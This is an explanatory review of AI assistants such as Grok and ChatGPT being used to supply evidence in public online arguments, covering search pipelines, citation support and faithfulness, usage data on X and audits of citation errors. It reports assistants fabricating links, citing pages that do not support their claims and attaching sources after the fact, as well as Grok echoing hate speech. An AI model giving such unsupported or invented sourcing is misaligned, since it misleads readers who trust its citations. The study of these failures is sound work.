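# AI Assistants as Suppliers of Evidence in Public Arguments: Source Accuracy, Trust and Effects on Collective Reasoning

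## What happens when someone brings an AI into an argument?

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok, is a program that answers questions in conversation and can usually search the web. It runs on a language model, a system that has learned from large amounts of text to write one word after another. People arguing in public now ask these assistants for sources or for a ruling on who is right, and often post the answer straight away. The practice is easiest to see on X (formerly Twitter), where anyone can call xAI's assistant, Grok, into a public thread by writing "@grok" in a post. A *fact-checking request* is a public post that asks an assistant whether another post is true, and the assistant's judgement (true, false, mixed or undecidable) is its *verdict*.

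In an invented thread, Joan posts that her city's 20 mph speed limit halved road deaths. Pete replies that the limit did nothing except slow the buses. After they argue for a while, Pete tags an AI assistant and asks whether the limit did nothing. Within seconds the assistant replies that road deaths fell from 12 in the year before the limit to 7 in the year after, that the limit therefore saved lives, and that "halved" is an exaggeration. It links to the city council's website and a local newspaper. Joan posts "there you go", and Pete doesn't reply.

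Both numbers in that reply may be right, and it can still mislead Joan, Pete and anyone reading along.

### From the question to the cited answer

The model first has to choose whether to search. X leaves that choice to Grok, which can search public posts on the platform as well as the web, and OpenAI's developer guide *Web search* describes a similar arrangement for its models. Without a search, the model answers from patterns it learned in training. This works well enough for the capital of Germany but badly for last year's road deaths in one city, because training data stops at some date and few texts would have mentioned the figure anyway. Any references in such an answer also need checking, because a fabricated reference is formatted like a real one, as *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) points out.

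When the assistant does search, it typically rewrites the question into one or more targeted queries, reads the first results, and may then send narrower queries, according to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*. A question about the latest cancer drugs that target a protein called CCR8 might become "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025". Saved memories can also change the query. If a user once mentioned being vegan, a request for restaurants may become a search for vegan restaurants. This is useful for finding restaurants, but a saved memory of someone's politics could skew a search in the same way without anyone else in the thread knowing.

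Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, saw this by reading the data stream behind ChatGPT's answers between March and July 2026. In the runs they could observe, ChatGPT 5.3 Instant and 5.5 Instant never searched for the user's exact words. When the question was in Chinese, both searched only in English about two-thirds of the time, which strongly affects whose pages turn up. Pete's phrase "did nothing" might become a search for "20 mph limit no effect", and the results may favour his view before the model has read any of them.

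Next, a search engine ranks pages and the model reads some of the results. OpenAI's developer guide lists three actions: searching, opening a page, and looking for text within a page. It lists the last two only for reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, so a faster model presumably writes from the search results alone. Jiang and colleagues found that an average run of ChatGPT 5.5 Instant sent one or two queries, retrieved about 23 main pages and cited six or seven, counting pages grouped under another citation. ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking, on a smaller set of questions, sent about 12 queries and retrieved more than 70 pages to cite about eight. When the researchers put the same question to 5.5 Instant twenty times, nearly 45% of the pages it found turned up in only one run.

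So if Joan had asked the same thing a minute later, she might have received different sources even if the assistant had no bias. A page that the search misses is unlikely to correct the answer. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) examined commercial questions and found that ChatGPT cited only pages its own search had retrieved. People with a stake in the answer know this, and a trade called generative engine optimization has developed to get pages into assistants' answers. The problem in Joan and Pete's thread is more ordinary, since the newspaper article repeats the council's press release and the two links amount to one source.

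The model then writes a reply using the question, some of the thread, the retrieved text, and the system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the company that runs it. It can misread a page, or fill a gap from memory without indicating it. It can also draw a conclusion that no page contains, as it did with "the limit saved lives" when the council had published only yearly counts. X warns that Grok may "missummarize" or miss context.

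An assistant's standing instructions can slant every answer it gives. In July 2025 xAI told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" (Fortune, 2025). That instruction could lead an assistant to discount Joan's newspaper before reading it. Days later, after Grok gave a run of offensive replies, a post from the @grok account attributed them to an instruction to match the tone and context of a post, which had led Grok to go along with earlier posts in the same thread, including hate speech. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced the explanation. Personalisation can also slant answers, though less visibly. Unless a user opts out, X may pass their profile, posts and interests to xAI so that Grok can tailor its answers, and Joan may then be reading a thread that contains an answer tailored to Pete.

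The last step is adding links. xAI's *Citations*, a developer page from August 2026, distinguishes the full list of addresses the model came across from the links inside the text, and the model determines when and where those links appear. Anthropic's 2025 documentation for Claude includes a small example of the whole sequence. Asked when the mathematician Claude Shannon was born, Claude searches for "claude shannon birth date", gets a Wikipedia page, and writes that Shannon was born on April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan. The excerpt that accompanies the sentence, which can run to 150 characters, contains the date but not the birthplace. The birthplace may well be further down the page, but a reader has to open it to find out. Finished products often hide even this much. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) describes the choice of sources, the writing and the display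 of links as black-box decisions by the platform.

### Citation support and citation faithfulness

A link beside a sentence can fail in two ways, and the terms for them are easy to confuse. *Citation support* is whether the cited page states or clearly implies the sentence that carries the link. The council's page supports "12" and "7" but not "saved lives", although the link comes right after those words. Audits of real assistants have repeatedly found links like this.

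*Citation faithfulness* is whether the model relied on the cited page or attached it afterwards. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) introduced the distinction. "RAG", or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering with the help of fetched documents. The paper's formal definition is stricter than the everyday sense, since a citation is faithful only if the document was among those retrieved, supports the statement, and causally influenced it.

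Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany, and cites a document that names Berlin as the capital. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have already had the answer and then searched for a document to support it, which they call post-rationalisation. The output is the same in both cases. A careless search for support could also lead the model to cite a page about Berlin's nightlife because it contains the word "Berlin".

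If a system writes the answer first and fetches evidence later, its links cannot reflect how it produced the answer. A system that writes text and links together can cite the sources that shaped its answer, but it may not. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) looked inside one small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and found that it added citations largely in response to shallow cues such as matching names.

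Comparing the sentence with the page cannot expose post-rationalisation, because a model that answers from memory will pick a page that agrees with it. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, therefore test whether changing the pages changes the answer. In Joan and Pete's case, the test would replace the 7 with a 9 in every retrieved page, including the titles, and repeat the question. The model would answer 9 if it was using the pages and 7 if it was relying on memory.

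Abbas and colleagues also argue that a page cannot confirm a claim unless the model got the claim from that page. That seems too strong for a public argument. A council table is evidence for the number 7 however the model got the number, and Pete can check it. But if a citation is unfaithful, readers can't be sure that the assistant looked at the pages before it answered, or that it would have answered differently if the pages had been different. It may have passed over three pages that contradicted its answer.

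### A private chat and a public reply

*Grok in the Wild* (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to reach Grok from a post on X. Users can mention @grok to get a public reply in the thread, or press a button on the post to open a private chat. Most other platforms offer only something like the private chat. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) gives Meta AI on Instagram as an example.

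In a private chat, the person who asks is also the person who reads the answer. Pete can push back, supply a missing detail or ask for the other side, and if he is wrong, he isn't embarrassed in front of others. He can also ask three times and post a screenshot of the answer he likes best, which is tempting because the sources vary so much between runs. Choosing a favourable answer is harder when the assistant replies in public. But most of the people who may see a public reply did not ask for it, and it answers a question that Pete worded. Typical public prompts in the data of Bobek and colleagues are as short as "Is this true?" and "Who is right?", and answering the second means naming a winner. Mei and colleagues call an assistant in this role a "truth arbiter", meaning one who decides a question that several users contest.

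X has an older system for correcting posts, called Community Notes. Users write the corrections, and X shows one only when raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Grok's reply appears in seconds, and neither Joan's side nor Pete's has vetted it.

### Compared with a link found by hand

If Pete had searched for himself and pasted a link, he would have looked at a page of results. *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) says that such a page shows whether the sources agree and who published each one. It also says that working through the results is slow and combining them is hard. An assistant does that work, which is a good reason to use one.

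The drawback is that the assistant chooses, summarises and judges the evidence in one step. If Pete hands Joan a link, she knows that he picked it. She can object to the source, or to his reading of it, or accept both and dispute what follows. Pete would probably have chosen a page that suited him, but everyone in the thread would have assumed that. The assistant's paragraph seems to come from a third party with no stake in the argument, and Joan would have to separate the source, the summary and the judgement before she could object to any of them. Biswas and Lin (2026) observe in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* that the same assistant may make a claim, name the authority for it and describe the evidence. It can even write "according to the official notice" without showing the notice.

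Checking an answer in detail takes time, so readers can rely instead on a *credibility heuristic*, a surface cue such as the presence of links. Metzger and Flanagin (2015), in *Psychological Approaches to Credibility Assessment Online*, list dozens of cues that affect whether people believe a web page, including good design, a recent date, citations and links to outside authorities. They see some sense in quick judgement, since nobody can check everything and simple rules sometimes work as well as careful ones. But a simple rule works only if the cue is informative. Someone who linked to a council table had at least found the table, but an assistant adds links routinely, so readers can probably infer less from a link than they used to.

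### What "better debate" can mean

People who disagree about whether assistants improve arguments are often measuring different things. There are at least five things to measure, and evidence about one does not settle the others.

1. *Truer beliefs.* Joan, Pete and the people reading along end up closer to the facts than they started. Testing this takes a question with a known answer and a record of what people believed before and after.
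2. *Evidence that both sides accept.* Pete may go on thinking the limit pointless and still grant that 12 and 7 are the right counts. The two of them then have something to argue from.
3. *Reasons actually exchanged.* People give grounds for their views, and the replies address those grounds. "There you go" counts for nothing here. If Pete had asked whether traffic also fell that year, that would have counted.
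4. *Confidence that fits the evidence.* People are well calibrated if about 80% of the claims they hold with 80% confidence turn out to be true. The same standard applies to an assistant, and hedging is no substitute for it: an answer full of "may" and "likely" can still be badly calibrated.
5. *Willingness to take part.* People join the argument, stay in it and come back, including those who turned out to be wrong. Correcting others in public often exposes a person to hostility, as Caramancion (2026), in *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X*, notes, so an assistant that delivers the correction might draw in people who would otherwise keep quiet. A public ruling might also drive the loser away.

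The speed limit example shows why confidence should be measured separately. There were 19 deaths over the two years. If the limit had no effect and each death was equally likely to fall in either year, there would still be about an 18% chance of 7 or fewer deaths in the second year. The counts are therefore only weak evidence for Joan, and anyone who flatly says "the limit saved lives" is much too confident, even if the claim is true.

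People's beliefs can become more accurate while their discussion gets worse, and the reverse can also happen. If the figures are right and Pete quietly believes them, his beliefs are more accurate, but nobody has given a reason and the conversation is over. If the council miscounted and the second figure should have been 11, Joan and Pete might both accept the 7, argue from it at length and in good faith, and end up further from the truth than Pete was at the start.

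Changes in people's willingness to take part also make everything else harder to measure. If Pete had the facts wrong and leaves, the average belief among the people still in the thread becomes more accurate, even though nobody has changed their mind.

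## Who asks AI assistants to settle public arguments, and what do they get back?

Pete tagged the assistant in public, so a researcher could count his request. If he had asked ChatGPT in another window and typed the answer into the thread himself, his post would have looked like any other. Nearly all the direct evidence therefore comes from X, and most of it concerns Grok. Surveys cover other assistants, but their questions are about how people get news or look things up, not whether they were in an argument at the time.

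### What people tell surveys

Across six countries, weekly use of AI tools rose from 18% of people in 2024 to 34% in 2025 (Reuters Institute, *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news*, 2026) and 51% in 2026 (Simon, *AI is becoming an information gateway*, 2026). In the institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026*, which Simon co-wrote, 38% of people had used AI to get information in the past week, up from 11% two years earlier. Fewer had used it to answer factual questions (18%) or get news (9%), although the news figure has tripled since 2024.

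The *Digital News Report 2026*, a larger survey from the same institute, covered almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. It found that 10% used chatbots for news each week, up from 7%, according to a summary by the University of Oxford. In the *News Report 2026* from Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, 21% of UK adults said they use AI tools for news. Differences in method probably explain at least some of the gap. Ofcom asks about the past month rather than the past week, and in 2025 it began encouraging people to count news they had merely come across, a change that it says raised reported news use on every platform.

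Young people use chatbots for news the most. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* cites *Digital News Report* figures of 17% for 18- to 24-year-olds and 5% for the oldest group. Use is also above average on the far left (16%) and the far right (15%), which the researcher Amy Ross Arguedas attributes to their greater interest in news. People in these groups are presumably also more likely to argue about news in public, so assistants may be more common in political threads than the national averages suggest.

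The survey question closest to Pete's situation asks how people check something they doubt. *'Grok, is this true?'* (Paisana, Couraceiro and colleagues, 2026) cites Portuguese data from 2025 in which about one person in three turned to a trusted news brand, an official source or a search engine, and one in ten to a chatbot. Among 18- to 24-year-olds, about one in five turned to a chatbot. The chatbot figures are probably higher now, because other uses of chatbots have grown fast since then.

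### Requests on X

*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) contains the largest count of fact-checking requests. It covers English-language requests to Grok and to Perplexity, an AI search assistant that people can also tag on X. The latest version, from September 2026, includes 1,555,275 requests made between February and September 2025, according to *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026). An earlier version included 1,671,841 requests, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two assistants. "Is this true?" was the most common message people sent Grok in its first six months on X, according to *Grok, is this true?*, an article by the news site Indicator.

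Two other teams, working from samples of Grok's replies, arrived at much higher shares.

| Study | Period | Material | Share asking for a fact-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renault and colleagues | Feb–Sept 2025 | English requests to Grok and Perplexity | 7.6% |
| Bobek and colleagues | March–May 2025 | 169,137 exchanges with Grok, any language | 17.8% |
| Mei and colleagues | Aug–Nov 2025 | 41,735 exchanges with Grok, any language | 21.7% |

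Differences in definition probably explain much of this spread. Bobek's and Mei's teams each had a language model read an exchange in context and assign it a purpose, which can catch requests in almost any wording. This greatly affects the totals. In the last week of August 2025, Mei and colleagues observed more than 7.1 million posts calling on Grok. Grok answered about 62% of such posts over their whole study, and if 21.7% of the answers were fact-checks, it produced nearly a million fact-checks that week, about half of them in English. At that rate, the English fact-checks alone would match Renault and colleagues' whole count of 1.56 million in three or four weeks. Some of the gap must be growth, since xAI had opened @grok to all X users that same month, but 1.56 million is better read as a minimum than as an estimate of all fact-checking requests.

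People kept asking Grok for fact-checks after the practice was no longer new. Wack and Warren took a 10% random sample of replies that tagged Grok in January and February 2026 and contained one of four phrases, such as "is this true" or "factcheck this". The sample contained 47,899 queries, which implies a total of about 8,000 a day from those phrases alone. Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *Who gets Grokked the most?* that by March 2026 tens of thousands of people were asking Grok for a fact-check every day.

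It is harder to say how many of these people are regulars. In a random sample of Grok's replies, Bobek and colleagues found that 76.8% of users appeared only once and 1.46% appeared five times or more, and they call adoption "widespread but shallow". But someone who tagged Grok ten times that spring could easily appear in the sample once and be counted as a one-time user, so the true share of one-time users must be lower, perhaps much lower.

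### Which side the askers are on

Americans who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while those who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. Renault and colleagues see this as a sign that attitudes to particular AI models are becoming polarised. If Joan and Pete were on opposite sides of American politics, they might prefer different assistants, and Joan might think that whichever one Pete tagged favoured his side.

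Democrats and Republicans both asked more often about posts by Republicans. Democrats may have been using the assistants against their opponents, but that would not explain why Republicans more often questioned their own side. They may see more Republican posts, either because X shows people accounts they agree with or because Republicans post more there. Republican posts may instead raise more doubt, and both assistants did rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often. Separating these explanations would require data on which posts each person saw and did not question.

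American party labels also don't apply to much of the world. Only 48.9% of the prompts in Bobek and colleagues' data were in English. The next most common languages were Spanish, Portuguese, Hindi and Arabic. The link between people's politics and their choice of assistant may be quite different in India or Brazil.

### Doubt, ammunition and mockery

Most people who tag Grok are not asking it to settle an argument. In the sample of Bobek and colleagues, 36.6% of prompts were requests for information, such as "Who is in this picture?", and 9.9% were jokes, such as "Based on my posts, roast me". Another 12.5% fell under debate, which covers challenging a view, looking for supporting arguments, and asking Grok's opinion. Examples include "Who is right?" and whether Messi is better than Ronaldo. These shares are approximate because a model labelled the prompts. When two research assistants labelled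 500 of the exchanges to check it, the model's average balanced accuracy was 0.77, where guessing would score 0.5.

Even a plain "@grok is this true?" can mean several things. Pete might type it under Joan's post because he doesn't know whether deaths halved. He might be certain that they didn't and want something to use against her. Or he might be asking as a joke because he thinks the claim is silly. He is likely to change his mind only if he is really unsure.

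Sincere doubt is easiest to see when people ask about a picture. In June 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, posted images in a dispute over protests in Los Angeles. Al Jazeera's *As millions adopt Grok to fact-check, misinformation abounds* reports that in nearly 68% of the 434 replies that tagged Grok, users asked it to confirm that the images were authentic or to supply context. Few readers could have verified the images themselves, and the answer mattered to people on both sides.

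Requests for material to use in an argument are harder to count. Mei and colleagues call Grok an "advocate" when it supplies a user with such material. When pairs of researchers sorted exchanges by role, one of their common disagreements was whether Grok was acting as an advocate or just providing information. This is unsurprising, because someone looking for material to use in a dispute has every reason to phrase the request as a neutral question. Bobek and colleagues provide indirect evidence. People who appeared more than once in their data used Grok for debate 18.6% of the time, against 10.3% for people who appeared once, and used it less for verification. More habitual users therefore seem to be more argumentative, although checking was still a large part of what they did.

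Wack and Warren give the most direct estimate of how many queries are mockery. They gave a language model each query with the post it questioned, and asked whether the user really wanted to know. The model classed 24.4% of all queries as rhetorical or as containing no question. Typical cases would be a jibe at the poster, or "is this true?" under obvious satire. The share was lower, about 14%, in the main sample, which excludes deleted posts and where 31,696 of 36,675 queries counted as sincere. The higher figure presumably includes many queries whose target post had been deleted, so the model had only "is this true?" to judge. Renault and colleagues excluded only about 5% of answers as humorous. Most people who type these phrases probably mean them at least partly as a question, while a sizeable minority probably don't.

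What people ask for varies greatly with the setting. Paisana and colleagues read 525 replies that tagged Grok under posts by Portuguese parties and their leaders in the ten weeks before the May 2025 election. Only 1% had a positive tone, and nearly half were too ambiguous to classify. The uses they identified included "opinion validation", where the user wants backing for a view, and "argumentation by proxy", where the user has Grok argue for them. They concluded that people used Grok mainly as a rhetorical resource and not to check facts. The sample was small and came from the feature's first weeks, but it suggests that people may use Grok differently under political posts than under disputed photographs.

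The asker's motive matters less to other people reading the thread. Pete may have been joking, but if Grok answers seriously, anyone who sees the reply later gets the same verdict that a sincere question would have produced.

### What comes back

Grok left more than a third of the posts in Mei and colleagues' counts unanswered. According to Wack and Warren, by October 2026 X was limiting replies to paying subscribers at times of high demand. When Grok does answer, it is fast, with a median reply time of 2.68 minutes in the spring of 2025 and 59 seconds in early 2026.

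Wack and Warren have the best data on what those replies contain. They excluded questioned posts that had since disappeared and those that were themselves replies, which left 29,294 posts. Surprisingly, only 15.5% of the questioned posts still online were replies, so Pete's case, in which two people have argued for a while and one asks for a ruling on the other's latest point, is less common. More often, a reader asks Grok about the post that started a thread.

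Among the posts that got an answer, Grok called 40.0% true and 37.9% false, gave a mixed verdict on 20.0% and declined to rule on 2.1%. Of the posts it called either true or false, it called 51.4% true. That share varied little by subject, from 49.4% for religion and identity to 58.3% for science and climate. It drops to 46.9% if each query is counted separately, because posts that Grok judged false attracted more questions.

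Wack and Warren conclude that people on X are about as likely to doubt something accurate as something inaccurate. This conclusion goes slightly beyond their data. Grok itself judged what was accurate, and an earlier version of it agreed with a professional fact-checker less than 60% of the time in one comparison. Asking whether something is true is also not quite the same as doubting it, since people also ask about good news they hope is true.

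Professional fact-checkers' verdicts are much less evenly split. In a collection of work by 39 fact-checking organisations, about 8% were "true". Fact-checkers choose which claims to examine, and they mostly choose ones that look false, whereas Grok takes whatever people send it. This makes Grok useful to someone who has posted an accurate claim and was not believed. If the council's figures had shown that deaths fell from 12 to 6, Joan could have got a public "true" within a minute, on a subject no fact-checking site would have covered. The public seems to have a fair idea of how often Grok answers "true". When Wack and Warren asked 1,000 American adults in September 2026 to estimate this, the median guess fell in the 45–54% band.

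Readers get much less help with the evidence. Only 30.4% of Grok's answers linked to a source or named one. Another 59.8% referred to sources without identifying them, in phrases like "reports say" or "searches show", and 9.8% gave a verdict with no evidence. The share with a working link must be lower than 30.4%, because naming a newspaper or an institution was enough to qualify. A language model sorted the answers, and the human check that Wack and Warren describe covered only the verdicts, so the exact percentages could be somewhat off. Errors seem unlikely to change the finding that most answers identified no source, since about a fifth of all answers would have to be misclassified for the sourced share to reach half.

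The reply in Joan and Pete's thread, with its two links, was therefore better sourced than most. A reader who gets "reports say deaths fell" has no cited page to check it against. They can ask Grok to name the reports, take the verdict on trust, or search for the reports themselves, which is the work the assistant was supposed to save them.

Few other people are likely to read the exchange. In Bobek and colleagues' data, the median reply had 44 impressions (appearances on someone's screen) and no likes, reposts or replies. Mei and colleagues checked Grok's replies after 48 hours and found that half had 20 views or fewer. The original post can be hugely popular, but the answer appears under the comment requesting it, often far down the thread. The median doesn't show the exceptions, though, and a single reply under a viral post could reach more people than thousands of ordinary ones.

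### Asking in private and posting elsewhere

All of this describes people who asked in public. Mei and colleagues excluded private chats with Grok from their study. Someone who consults ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini and then argues on Reddit, on Facebook or in a family group chat leaves no tag to search for. They may paste the answer, with or without a label, or put it in their own words.

This hidden use could easily exceed visible use. If 18% of people across six countries use AI to answer factual questions in a given week, the questions that come up during arguments would outnumber the requests on X even if they were only a small fraction of the total. Bobek and colleagues suggest that users may avoid tagging Grok repeatedly because relying on AI in public can damage their reputation. Anyone worried about that can ask privately and present the answer as their own knowledge.

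People who ask assistants in private probably have a different mix of motives, too, from those who ask in public. They can post only the answers they like, so the AI-written material in arguments should lean towards the views of the people who post it, even if the assistants are perfectly balanced. The public data can't show how large this effect is, and may well understate how often people use assistants to find support for their own side.

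Chat logs would help only in part. Mei and colleagues summarise studies of large collections of private conversations with assistants as finding mostly productivity uses, such as programming and producing academic writing and other content. But a log doesn't show whether the user later posted the text in a public thread. To find out, researchers would need both the chat log and the public posts from the same person, and people who pass off an assistant's answers as their own are unlikely to volunteer.

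## Do the cited pages support what the assistant says?

Joan and Pete could open the links in the answer they got. In audits from 2024 to 2026, most links in assistants' ordinary answers led to real pages, but those pages often failed to support the sentence beside the link. It is hard to say how often, because even within one study the share of unsupported statements ranged from 12.5% for one product to 97.5% for another.

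### How a citation fails

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, separates three questions about a source: whether it exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is good enough for the purpose. The failures below concern the first two questions and are listed roughly from easiest to hardest to notice.

In the worst case, the cited page doesn't exist. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a catalogue of real errors published by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, has several examples. ChatGPT linked to a Wikipedia article on the "European Union Enlargement Goals for 2040", but neither the article nor the policy exists. Gemini linked to articles that Norway's public broadcaster, NRK, had never published, and NRK worried that readers would think it had quietly taken them down. Some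 invented references are on topic and credited to real researchers, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*.

A cited page can also be real but irrelevant to the question. When someone asked why the Gulf of Mexico was becoming the Gulf of America, Perplexity listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT, including articles on first-class train seats and a 2012 mumps outbreak. The answer referred to only three of the nine.

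A bad citation is harder to catch when the page is on the right topic but doesn't contain the claim, because the headline fits. ChatGPT gave precise figures for China's exports that a journalist at the Swiss broadcaster SRF couldn't find in either of the two cited pages. The figures may have been right, but readers couldn't use the links to check them. Similarly, a table of yearly deaths doesn't support the claim "The limit saved lives", because it doesn't show whether the limit caused any change.

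Sometimes the page supports only a weaker claim. Perplexity stated that Vladimir Putin had been president for 25 years, probably because one source said he had ruled for that long. He was prime minister for four of those years. Copilot took a politician's praise of NATO from an interview and presented it as fact. Small changes like these matter in an argument because people often disagree about the part the assistant added. Joan and Pete, for example, could easily agree that deaths fell, but they disagree about why.

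Finally, the page may support the sentence but be a copy of the original source. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (2025) found that AI search tools cited syndicated and copied versions of news articles, and Techzine gives reposts on Yahoo News as an example. Perplexity credited the Belgian broadcaster RTBF with earthquake reports that came almost entirely from news agencies. Readers who check such links will find support for the claim, but they can mistake several copies of one agency report for independent confirmation.

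### Counting the failures

Auditors usually measure citation support by splitting an answer into statements and comparing each statement with each source. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), one of the broadest audits so far, uses this method and builds two grids for every answer. One records which sources each statement cites, and the other records which sources support it.

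Suppose the reply to Pete had also covered the buses, and the assistant had listed three pages: the council's, the newspaper's (which repeats the council's figures) and the bus company's. The two grids might combine like this:

| Statement | Council | Newspaper | Bus company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths fell from 12 to 7 | cited, supports | cited, supports | – |
| The limit saved lives | cited | – | – |
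| "Halved" is an exaggeration | supports | supports | – |
| Bus journeys take two minutes longer | – | cited | supports |

Let C be 1 where a statement cites a page and 0 elsewhere, and let S be 1 where a page supports a statement and 0 elsewhere. The main measures are then:

| Measure | Formula | This answer |
|---|---|---|
| Statements supported | rows with at least one S = 1 ÷ all rows | 3 ÷ 4 = 75% |
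| Citation accuracy | Σ(C × S) ÷ ΣC | 2 ÷ 4 = 50% |
| Citation thoroughness | Σ(C × S) ÷ ΣS | 2 ÷ 5 = 40% |
| Sources used | pages cited at least once ÷ pages listed | 2 ÷ 3 = 67% |
| Source necessity | fewest pages that cover every supported statement ÷ pages listed | 2 ÷ 3 = 67% |

DeepTRACE reports the opposites of the first and fourth of these, *unsupported* statements and *uncited* sources, and excludes filler sentences from the first.

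The statement about buses counts as supported because one of the listed pages supports it, even though the link beside it goes to the wrong page. A reader who opened only the link beside each statement would confirm one of the four. So "75% supported" and "25% confirmed" both describe this answer fairly. The last two rows of the table happen to be equal, but they count different pages. The answer cites the council's and the newspaper's pages, but the pages needed for its supported statements are the council's and the bus company's, because the newspaper's page adds nothing.

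Some audits instead report the share of answers in which every statement is supported. Joan and Pete's answer would fail this test. Longer answers are more likely to fail. If each statement independently had a 90% chance of being supported, an answer with three statements would pass 73% of the time and one with 20 would pass 12% of the time.

None of these measures tests whether the answer is true. A correct statement with an irrelevant link counts against the assistant, while a false statement counts in its favour if the cited page makes the same error. The measures also don't test citation faithfulness, which is whether the assistant actually used the cited page to produce its answer.

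### Links to pages that don't exist

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports the largest test of web addresses. The researchers' program requested each address a model had cited and, if the address failed, looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They called a dead address "stale" if the archive held a copy from any date, and "hallucinated" if it held none.

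Ten models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic answered 100 research questions in English and Chinese. Between 5.4% and 18.5% of their links were dead, depending on the model. The share of links that were fabricated ranged from 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 13.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research mode, in which the assistant runs many searches and writes a long report. Rao and colleagues call their fabrication rates lower bounds, but it seems safer to treat them as rough estimates, because the web archive is incomplete and a real page that it never saved would count as fabricated once it disappeared.

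The two deep research agents together fabricated 10.7% of their links, against 4.8% for the eight models with ordinary search. The combined rate makes deep research look worse than it is because almost three-quarters of the deep research links came from Google's Gemini agent. OpenAI's agent fabricated only 3.5% of its links, a lower rate than any of the ordinary search models except the two Claudes.

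Longer lists of links weren't more reliable. In a second test, on questions written by experts in 32 fields, GPT-5.1 gave an average of 46.4 links per question, and 8.5% of them were dead. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an average of 10.7, and 4.2% were dead. On average, that is about four dead links per GPT-5.1 answer and about one for every two Gemini answers. The share of dead links also varied by subject. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was 17.4% in healthcare and medicine and 4.0% in mathematics.

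The rates are much higher when the task is to find one particular page. In the Columbia Journalism Review test, researchers took excerpts from 200 news articles and asked eight AI search tools for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The excerpts were easy to trace, since Google returned the original article within its first three results. The tools were wrong more than 60% of the time, according to Fortune. Techzine reports that more than half of the answers from Gemini and from Grok 3, then in beta, led to fabricated or broken addresses. Someone who pastes a quotation into a thread and asks where it came from sets much the same task. For a question like Pete's, any page with the right figures will do, so the rate should be much lower.

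Fabricated addresses are also the easiest failure to fix, because a program can detect them without understanding the page. Rao and colleagues released urlhealth, an 83-line program that sorts addresses into live, dead but archived, probably fabricated, and unknown. They let three models use it while answering 435 questions and replace any link that failed. Confirmed dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

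The status of 10% to 20% of the final links remained unknown, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visitors. When the researchers opened a sample of these links in a real browser, 89% were live or only blocked. The model also has to be capable enough to act on the tool's results. A small model, gpt-5-nano, kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged, and 7.5% of its final links were still dead.

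The tool does nothing about the other failures. The mumps article would pass, because it is a perfectly good page about mumps.

### Pages that don't support the sentence

SourceCheckup is an automated test of medical citations. It generates questions like those people ask on medical forums, collects an assistant's answers, splits them into statements and has GPT-4 judge whether the cited sources support each one. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports an early version from February 2024, which used 1,200 questions and compared more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. Between 50% and 90% of responses were not fully supported, depending on the model. Even for GPT-4 with web retrieval, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported. At that rate, most answers with several statements will contain at least one that its sources don't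 support.

A language model may be unreliable at checking another model's work, so comparisons with doctors' judgements matter here. Physicians reviewed hundreds of the same statements and sources, and GPT-4 agreed with their consensus more often than they agreed with one another, according to Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the final version in *Nature Communications*, also reports independent assessments by doctors that support the results. This is good evidence about the models of 2024. The disagreement among doctors also shows that whether a source supports a statement is partly a matter of judgement, even for experts reading the source.

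The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), carried out with the BBC, is the largest study of news answers and used human judges throughout. In late May and early June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT (running GPT-4o), Copilot, Gemini (running 2.5 Flash) and Perplexity. Some broadcasters added their own questions, bringing the total to more than 3,000 answers, but the main results use only the 2,709 answers to the shared questions. Journalists rated each answer on accuracy, sourcing, context, editorialising and whether it distinguished opinion from fact.

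In the study, 45% of answers had at least one significant issue, meaning one that could materially mislead a reader. Including minor issues, the figure was 81%. Sourcing was the most common significant problem, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20%.

Gemini accounts for much of that 31%. It had significant sourcing problems in 72% of answers, against 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall figure would have been about 18%. Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers. In 54%, it credited an organisation without linking to that organisation's work, or made some other sourcing claim that readers couldn't verify. One answer offered a breakdown "drawing from NPR sources", but none of the 11 sources it listed came from NPR, the American broadcaster.

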